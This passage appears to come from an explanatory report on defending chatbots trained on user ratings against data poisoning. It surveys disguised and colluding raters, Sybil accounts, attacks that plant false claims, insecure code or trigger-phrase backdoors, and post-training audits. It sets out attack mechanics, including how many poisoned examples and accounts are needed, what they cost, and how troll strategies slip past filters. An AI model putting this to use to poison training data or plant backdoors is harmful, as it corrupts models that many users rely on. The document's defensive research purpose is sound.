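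All these figures assume that the model recognizes 80% of false labels. If trolls find a subject on which it recognizes only 20%, their false labels disagree with the model's predictions no more often than a helper's true ones. The trolls can then flip all ten labels without looking different from helpers, and about eight will get past even the combined method. The gaslight trolls in SafetyMix exploited a similar weakness.

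### How disguised workers gain influence

Researchers first studied this kind of disguise in crowdsourcing, where many people label the same items for small payments. Under Dawid and Skene's reliability weighting, a worker who always lies gets little influence. But a worker who agrees with the others on most items earns a high weight and keeps it on the few items where they lie. A worker with an estimated error rate of 5% can outvote seven workers with estimated error rates of 40%.

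Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, calculated how much damage malicious workers could do while behaving like honest ones. Their simulated attacker knew the weighting method and all the honest workers' labels. The attacker tried to change as many final answers as possible while keeping the malicious workers' estimated reliability high. These workers lied where the outcome was easier to overturn and agreed with the others elsewhere.

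The researchers added these workers to three real datasets. In one, 64 people had supplied 17,729 judgements about whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine. When 27% of the workers were malicious, the attack changed nearly half of the final answers. Malicious workers who answered at random, or always contradicted the likely answer, had little effect. Two disguised workers who supplied 250 labels each changed more than 10% of the answers.

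The attack changed at most about 2% of answers in a dataset of tweets. Each tweet had 20 labels, compared with about eight for each smile. The number of labels can't be the only reason for the difference, because the third dataset, pairs of product descriptions, had three labels per pair and was still less vulnerable than the smiles. People may disagree more about smiles, which would leave more close votes to overturn.

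The attacker in these tests knew far more than a typical chatbot user would. When Miao and colleagues let the attacker see the honest workers' labels for only 30% of the items, the attack was weaker but still beat the simpler ones, and the malicious workers still looked reliable. The results measure how many answers the attack changed, and some of those answers may already have been wrong.

In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues designed an attack that does not require knowledge of the weighting method. The malicious workers also choose which items to label, as chatbot users can choose what to discuss and rate. On four real datasets, the attack did substantially better than earlier ones with the same number of labels. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) proposes two defences that substantially reduced the errors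 caused by its own attacks.

Usually only one person rates a chatbot's response, so a disguised troll has nobody to outvote. But soft PURR has a similar weakness to Dawid and Skene's method, because it is more lenient toward a suspicious label from a user with a good record. Per-user+example removal, however, checks the labels of a user with a perfect record as strictly as those of a user just below the threshold.

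### Building a good record first

An attacker can also behave honestly for a while and then start lying. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) describes a lazy version of this, in which workers label the first few items accurately and the rest at random.

A filter that adds up a user's whole history reacts slowly when an honest user starts giving false labels. Suppose a troll gives 20 honest labels and then ten false ones. With the same judging model, we expect disagreements on 4 of the honest labels and 8 of the false ones, which is 12 out of 30, or 40%. Per-user removal with θ at 0.5 catches this troll only 6% of the time, so on average more than nine of the ten false labels survive, compared with about two under the combined method.

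Judging the last ten labels separately would catch the troll 97% of the time. But more frequent checks mean more chances to remove a helper by mistake. A helper whose 30 labels are checked in three groups of ten has a 1.9% chance of being removed.

Checks also have to continue for as long as the company uses someone's data. The test for Chatbot Arena voters covers only their first 100 votes, so an attacker could vote honestly 100 times and then start cheating. If a company releases a new model every five hours, as Cursor has done, a troll's false ratings may also affect users before the troll's record looks suspicious.

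### Spreading the attack over many accounts

Sybil accounts are accounts that one attacker runs while pretending to be many people. They weaken per-user removal by keeping each account's record short, which leaves the filter less evidence about each account. If an attacker splits 100 false labels evenly among ten accounts, about three labels get through on average, compared with 20 if each label comes from a separate account.

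Exempting users with short records protects many helpers but would let all 100 through. The developer can instead apply per-example removal to new accounts, or leave their ratings out until they have a longer record. Leaving them out could discard a lot of honest data if most people rate only a few responses.

#### Reputation scores for workers who may collude

Sybil accounts can also support each other's false labels. Jagabathula and colleagues designed two scores to find malicious workers, including groups that cooperate. They assumed that most workers are honest, and both scores use only the items on which workers disagree.

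The soft penalty gives each side of a disagreement one penalty point, split equally among the workers on that side. A worker's score is their average penalty over all disputed items, and a high score suggests a bad worker. If four people mark a message safe and one marks it unsafe, the four get 0.25 points each and the dissenter gets 1. But colluders can beat this method by outnumbering the honest workers on each item, even if they are a minority overall. If five honest workers disagree with six colluders on an item, the honest workers get 0.20 points each and the colluders get 0.17.

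For the hard penalty, one person on each side of a disputed item takes the whole point. The algorithm chooses these people so as to spread the points as evenly as possible, then adds up each worker's points instead of averaging them. Suppose 50 honest workers label ten items each, so that each of 100 items has five honest labels, and six colluders mislabel every item. The honest side's 100 points can be spread over 50 people, two each, while the colluders' 100 points fall on six people, who get 16 or 17 each. The disadvantage is that honest people who label many disputed items can also collect many points.

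Jagabathula and colleagues tested both scores on five real datasets with six ways of combining labels. Removing up to ten workers with the hard penalty raised accuracy by 9.8% on average. Much of that gain came from one algorithm that performs badly when some people label far more items than others. With a simple majority vote, average accuracy rose from 78.8% to 81.7%. These gains are optimistic because the researchers reported the best result from removing between one and ten workers, and a developer without the true labels could not tell how many to remove.

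Many of the removed workers had given nearly every item the same label, or labels unrelated to the true answers. Others were accurate on only one of the two kinds of item. When the questions are subjective, this may just reflect an unusual opinion. The datasets therefore give little evidence about deliberate collusion.

The researchers also simulated groups of 100 workers, about 30 of them malicious, and removed ten from each group. Between 70% and 94% of those removed were either malicious or honest but less than 85% accurate. The simulated attackers labelled at random or always gave the same answer, so none disguised themselves like the attackers Miao and colleagues studied. Miao and colleagues argue that such attackers would get past these scores by agreeing with the majority on enough items, but they did not test this.

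#### What extra accounts can achieve

Jagabathula and colleagues also proved that some damage is unavoidable. Suppose honest workers never make mistakes and each item has r honest labels. An attacker with k accounts can then make the true answer impossible to determine, in the worst case, for at least

½ · ⌊k/r⌋

items, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 accounts and five honest labels per item, that is ten items. With ten honest labels per item, it is five. No method of combining the labels can avoid this if it has no other information about the workers or items. Collecting more labels per item reduces the damage, but this is rarely possible in private chats.

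Having an honest majority also matters. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* presents an algorithm that can estimate workers' error rates even if almost half of them collude perfectly, but an attacker with enough cheap accounts could exceed that share.

### Planting a claim through ordinary ratings

Hillel and colleagues studied an attacker who writes prompts that sometimes lead the model to make a chosen false claim, then gives a thumbs up to the responses that contain it.

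In the main tests, the researchers trained Zephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 rated examples. The attacker supplied 10% of these, and the rest came from an ordinary preference dataset. The researchers used KTO, a preference-tuning method that learns from separate good and bad ratings. They tested the model by asking it to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal. It chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack.

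The model's score on a short general-knowledge test stayed about the same, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the problem. Similar attacks raised the rate at which it chose false financial news from 34% to 80.7%, and led it to write insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming answers.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer questions about facts in its own words. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with 10% to 40% poisoned, and the model still gave its original answers about the animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it made the false claims in 16% of its answers. The multiple-choice results therefore exaggerate the effect ordinary users would have seen. Hillel and colleagues suggest that code was different because the model could already write the insecure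 version, so training only had to make that version more likely.

#### A smaller effect with another training method

The effect was also small with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. The model chose the false claim about 11% of the time and made it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these rates comparable to the KTO results, but they are far below 51% or 65%. The researchers tested only one size of training set with DPO, so a larger attack might work better.

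*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible theoretical explanation for the difference that Hillel and colleagues found. It compares DPO with training through a reward model. The results suggest that the further the attacker's target is from the original model, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near the original compared with reward-model training. The paper does not analyse KTO, so this explanation may not apply.

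Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, asked how few labels an attacker would have to reverse to make DPO produce a chosen model. For a simplified class of models, they proved that the number is at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

Here ‖g‖ measures how strongly training on the clean data would push the model away from the attacker's target, and β is a DPO setting that affects the strength of each label. If ‖g‖ is 10 and β is 0.1, the attacker must reverse at least 50 labels. Mixing the reversed labels with honest ones may help them get past a filter but doesn't lower this minimum. The formula doesn't directly apply to full language models, where the effect of reversing a label changes during training.

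Stronger models can still produce the responses the attacker needs. Hillel and colleagues found that GPT-5 produced the planted content about 43% of the time in response to their prompts. They did not train GPT-5 on the resulting ratings, so they showed only that the first step of the attack works on a more capable model.

#### Which filters might catch it

Hillel and colleagues did not test any filters. Judging from how the attack and the filters work, a toxicity classifier would almost certainly miss the attack, because the text is not abusive.

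How well per-example removal works would depend on what the judging model knows. A current model that can review code would probably recognize many of the insecure programs. False financial news would be harder to recognize without recent information. A claim about an invented animal contradicts no specific fact, although a good judge might notice the lack of evidence for it.

A judge trained on the users' own ratings would probably do worse, because most of the 200 poisoned examples would train it to approve the claim. Keeping each user's data in one fold would prevent this only if the attacker had a single account.

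Per-user removal relies on the same judge, so it would fail in the same cases. Limiting each user to ten ratings would be more useful against a single account, since it would exclude 190 of its 200 poisoned examples.

The developer could also look for responses that repeat a claim supplied in the prompt. The attack on facts depends on getting the model to say something it would not normally say, so the prompt has to introduce the idea. To check for this, the developer could ask the current model the same question without the user's added material and see whether it makes the same claim. This check would wrongly flag many honest requests to summarize, translate or edit a text, so the developer should inspect flagged examples more closely instead of deleting them automatically. It would also be less useful for insecure code, which a model may write without much prompting.

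Grouping conversations by meaning could help too, because 200 approving ratings for the same obscure claim would be unusual. Removing exact duplicates would not be enough, because the attack worked at least as well when Hillel and colleagues varied the wording of their prompts.

### Making accounts more expensive

Filtering and account checks work best together, because a filter limits how many false ratings each account can get into the training set and account checks make each account harder to obtain. Suppose an attacker wants 200 false ratings to survive filtering, and the developer accepts at most ten ratings per account. Under the ten-label assumptions, an attacker who flips half of each account's ratings needs about 73 accounts against per-user removal and 268 against the combined method. At $5 per account, that is $365 or $1,340. But if the judging model recognizes only a fifth of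 the false ratings, about 25 accounts, costing $125, are enough even against the combined method.

#### Identity checks

Jagabathula and colleagues note that Sybil attacks are harder to carry out on crowdsourcing sites because workers usually have to provide payment details, such as a bank account. Most chatbot users are not paid, so a developer would need another check, such as a phone number or a payment card. The developer could let anyone use the chatbot but train only on ratings from verified accounts.

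This would exclude honest people who can't or don't want to identify themselves, and their needs and tastes may differ from those of the remaining users. It also doesn't stop an attacker who buys or steals established accounts, which may have years of honest ratings.

#### Limits on each user's contribution

In experiments by Miao and colleagues, the damage grew with the number of labels each malicious worker supplied, which supports limiting how much data each person can supply. A developer worried about planted claims could limit only how many ratings one person can supply on the same narrow topic, so that an enthusiastic helper who rates 50 responses on different subjects would lose little.

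Per-account limits do little when accounts are free, because an attacker can open more. They are still worth having because they force the attacker to create a group of accounts, which the developer may be able to detect.

#### Finding coordinated accounts

*Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways to find Sybil accounts. A company can compare technical information such as IP addresses, study the links between accounts, group people by their answers, or ask questions to which it already knows the answer.

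Ju and colleagues checked the crowdworkers who labelled their BlenderBot 3 messages by mixing one conversation with a known answer into each worker's assignment. They discarded all the labels from anyone who got it wrong. A chatbot could similarly ask users to rate an occasional response of known quality. This should catch careless raters, but a disguised troll can answer the test correctly and lie elsewhere.

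Some poisoned data has labels that look right and can pass such tests. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack on image-generation models that uses specially altered images to pass both known-answer checks and trust scores for individual labellers. The attack assumes the attacker can get access to the people who label the data.

Comparing the topics that users rate may reveal more. Suppose 0.5% of honest ratings concern an obscure topic, and each user supplies ten ratings. If users chose topics independently, only about one in 70,000 would rate that topic three or more times, so dozens of accounts doing so would be strong evidence of coordination. Real users' choices are less random, because a nurse may ask about the same drug repeatedly and a news story may send thousands of people to the same subject in a day. The developer should therefore have someone examine such a group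 of accounts before deleting its data.

An attacker can respond by using each account for only one rating on the topic, which requires more accounts. *Man vs. Machine* (2014), a study of detecting malicious crowdworkers, points out that attackers can also change their behaviour or pollute the detector's training data. A company that retrains its detector on recent accounts therefore needs some confirmed examples of honest and malicious users that attackers could not have influenced.

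Technical information also produces false alarms, since students at a university or colleagues in an office may share an IP address. It raises privacy concerns too, especially if a company keeps it alongside people's conversations. A company could look for coordinated accounts before it removes user IDs, then pass on only a random group number with each rating. The people preparing the training data could then limit each group's influence without knowing who was in it.

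## How much missed poison is too much

A filter with 95% recall misses one poisoned example in 20. If trolls send 200, about ten get through, and if they send 10,000, about 500 do. Whether that is too many depends on the attack. Some attacks work once a certain number of poisoned examples reach the training set, however much honest data it also contains. Others work only if poisoned examples make up a certain share of the data, so adding honest data weakens them.

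### When a fixed number is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into ordinary text. The documents trained a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and larger models were trained on more clean text. At the standard ratio of text to parameters, the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

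The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger phrase as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough for a successful attack at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

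Fine-tuning is closer to what happens with users' chats, and the results were similar. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger phrase. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. According to a curve fitted to the results, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a training set of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. They warn that other curves could fit equally well. They also poisoned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes they tried.

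The number of poisoned examples needed still depends on the developer's learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model's weights. On GPT-3.5, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned examples for 80% success at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

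In these experiments the attacker also wrote the responses, but Hillel and colleagues found something similar for attackers limited to prompts and ratings. After they added 100 poisoned ratings to 10,000 clean ones, the model chose false financial news over true news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without them. They attribute this to the poisoned ratings all pushing the model the same way, while most honest ratings concern other things and so don't counteract them. This was again a multiple-choice test, so it exaggerates the effect on ordinary answers.

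### What the attacker has to send

If an attacker needs a fixed number of examples to survive, the number to send is

examples sent = survivors needed / (1 − recall)

An attacker who needs 100 poisoned ratings to survive a filter with 95% recall must submit 100 / 0.05, or 2,000 ratings. If the developer accepts at most ten ratings from each account, the attacker needs 200 accounts. The table uses the earlier price of $5 per account.

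| Recall | Poisoned ratings sent | Accounts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10 | $50 |
| 50% | 200 | 20 | $100 |
| 80% | 500 | 50 | $250 |
| 95% | 2,000 | 200 | $1,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1,000 | $5,000 |

The last few points of recall raise the attacker's costs the most. Raising recall from 50% to 80% multiplies those costs by 2.5, while raising it from 95% to 99% multiplies them by five. Even so, $5,000 is not much for someone who wants to influence a chatbot with millions of users.

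A fixed number of poisoned ratings also gets easier to hide as a chatbot collects more ratings. BlenderBot 3's users gave 94,428 ratings, so 2,000 poisoned ones would have been about 2% of the total. In a set of ten million, they would be 0.02%.

The recall in this formula has to be measured on the attacker's own data, where it may be far below the filter's average. On SafetyMix, soft PURR found 95% of the false labels from standard trolls but only 7% of those from gaslight trolls, who sent hard unsafe messages and marked them all safe. An attacker who needed 100 false labels to survive the filter would have to send 2,000 as a standard troll but only about 108 as a gaslight troll.

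### When the share matters

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poison that gives a model a hidden preference for a person, country or religion. They tested it by asking the model to name its favourites. The poison's success depended on the share of poisoned examples in the training data, not on their number. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000.

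Some attacks on preference data may also need to poison a minimum share of it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr on backdoors planted through human preferences. In that study, poisoning less than about 5% of the preferences failed to produce a trigger that worked on harmful requests in general.

A fixed number and a fixed share differ greatly for a large chatbot. The table assumes a filter that catches 95% of the poison and removes no honest ratings.

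| Honest ratings | Poisoned ratings sent, if 100 must survive | Poisoned ratings sent, if survivors must be 5% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | about 10,500 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | about 105,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | about 1,050,000 |

In the last column, the attacker has to send slightly more ratings than all the honest users combined. On a popular chatbot, a mediocre filter would probably stop an attack that large.

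Wrongly removing honest ratings also helps an attacker who needs poison to make up a certain share of the remaining data, but not one who only needs to get 100 poisoned examples past the filter. If the filter in the middle row wrongly removed 20% of the honest ratings, the first attacker would need only about 84,000 poisoned ratings instead of 105,000.

Damage to a model's general quality also tends to depend on the share, as it did in Ju and colleagues' unfiltered tests. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage in language models by corrupting part of their training text. They compared each poisoned model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching clean model, and found that the relative increase, Δ, roughly followed

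Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Both varied with model size and training time. A filter that removes 95% of a small amount of poison cuts ε to about a twentieth. If a is 1, the damage also falls to a twentieth, but if a is 0.5, more than a fifth of it remains. When a is below 1, the first few poisoned examples do a disproportionate share of the harm, so the filter removes a smaller share of the damage than of the poison.

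It isn't clear why some attacks need a fixed number of poisoned examples and others need a share of the data. This may be because honest data rarely contains an attacker's trigger phrase, so nothing in it contradicts the planted behaviour, whereas ordinary answers counteract a general liking for some country. But Rando and Tramèr's attack used a trigger and still needed a share, so this can't be the whole explanation. A developer who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect should assume that a fixed number is enough, because that case is harder to defend against.

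### When honest data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found cases where adding clean data made an attack work better. The simplest involved a small network that reads handwritten digits. They fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then mistook 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for 7s. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, that error rate rose to 60.5%.

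In the first training set, the false label always came with both a digit from 0 to 4 and a patch, so the network could not learn which one mattered. The clean images showed the same digits without the label 7, which left the patch as the predictor of that label. Adding more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead did not provide this contrast, and the figure fell to 6.2%.

The same thing happened in two small language models. Clarke and colleagues trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared, but it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind of task, it responded in German to 72% of prompts containing the name. General instruction data had no such effect in this experiment.

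Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. The strength of the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to make the model link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers set a at 50 and c at 1,500 for illustration. With those values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76.

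The formula can also be used to estimate the effect of a partial filter. Removing half of the 5,000 poisoned examples lowers L only from 0.76 to 0.62, while removing 95% of them lowers it to 0.14. Removing poisoned examples always lowers L, so an imperfect filter is still worth using. This agrees with the experiments, in which Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the behaviour even when they were mixed with 100,000 clean ones.

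The greater danger is testing suspicious data on its own. Suppose a filter sets aside the ratings from a group of accounts, and the developer trains a small model on only those ratings to see whether they do any harm. The model behaves normally, so the developer puts the ratings back among the honest ones, where they still plant the behaviour. A safer test is to train one model on all the data and another on everything except the suspicious part, then compare the two.

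How often this would happen with real users is unknown. Clarke and colleagues constructed the poison themselves and did not test large language models. In one setting, the poisoning also worked without any clean data, given enough poisoned examples.

### When the text gives nothing away

Some poisoned data contains nothing that a content filter can detect. The main filters that Draganov and colleagues tried flagged less than 6% of their poisoned data, about the same as the false-alarm rate on clean data. One of these filters was a language model that the researchers had told about the attack.

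A filter that removes poisoned and honest data at the same rate leaves the poisoned share unchanged. It also does little against an attack that needs a fixed number of poisoned examples. At 6% recall, an attacker who needs 100 examples to get past the filter has to send about 106.

Knowing who sent the data might help in such cases. Draganov and colleagues recommend that developers combine records of where data came from with checks on the whole dataset and on the trained model. But the user-level filters described so far would probably fail, because they build each user's record by judging examples one at a time, and an account whose examples all look sound would have a perfect record.

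Per-account limits, identity checks and searches for coordinated accounts don't depend on the text, so they could still help. The developer can also retrain without a suspicious group of accounts and see whether the model's behaviour changes. That works only if most of the attacker's accounts are in the group. If 400 poisoned examples are spread evenly over 20 groups and the attack needs 100, removing any one group leaves 380, so the model behaves as before.

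No one appears to have tested whether any of this stops poison that content filters can't see. Draganov and colleagues' poison consisted of complete prompts and responses, and most of their training sets contained nothing else. That resembles buying data from a dishonest supplier more than collecting ratings from the public, and the useful identity to filter purchased data by would be the supplier's.

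### Checks after training

Since some poison will get past any filter, the developer also has to examine the trained model. The most direct check is to ask the old and new versions the same questions and compare their answers. If a planted claim appears in 1% of the new model's answers on some topic, 300 questions on that topic give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It is hard to know which topic to ask about. A planted claim must have come from the new training data, so the developer can take questions from that data, especially from subjects that suddenly became popular.

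A better score on general tests after an update doesn't show that the training data was clean. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* that poisoned data can raise a model's benchmark scores while planting a hidden behaviour.

Draganov and colleagues tried several ways of auditing their poisoned models. In one, they asked the model directly about its preferences and had a second model judge the answers. The judge flagged a problem in every test of the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. An automated tool that holds longer conversations with the model barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Direct questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger, which is unsurprising, since an auditor is unlikely to guess the trigger.

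#### Holding back a release

A company can give a new version to a small group of users first and wait before releasing it to everyone. This limits the harm if something is wrong and gives the company more time to investigate the accounts behind the new data. A release cycle as short as Cursor's leaves little time for this.

Someone also has to be able to stop the release. *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update* reports that OpenAI released the update despite expert testers' doubts, and afterwards began to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch and added an early "alpha" testing phase. OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It made these changes because honest ratings had pushed the model towards sycophancy, but blocking a launch would stop a poisoned update just as well.

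#### Going back to an earlier version

OpenAI could return users to an earlier version of GPT-4o within days because the flattery was obvious to many people. A false claim about an obscure subject might go unnoticed for months, and by then the company may have trained several newer models on the same data.

Going back to an earlier version of the model leaves the poisoned ratings in the company's logs, so the next training run can plant the behaviour again. The company therefore has to find the bad ratings or leave out the whole batch, and for that it needs a record of which ratings went into each version. If it trains each version from the previous one, it also has to go back to a version from before the first poisoned batch.

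Further training on clean data is sometimes an alternative. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards almost eliminated the backdoor. With GPT-3.5, 100 examples that directly taught the correct behaviour cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, but a developer can write such examples only after discovering what the attacker planted. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some poison from the first stage of training survived later clean training, especially in larger models, and that ordinary capability tests did not reveal it. Retraining from a version that was not trained on the poisoned data is safer, provided the company has kept one and knows when the data arrived.
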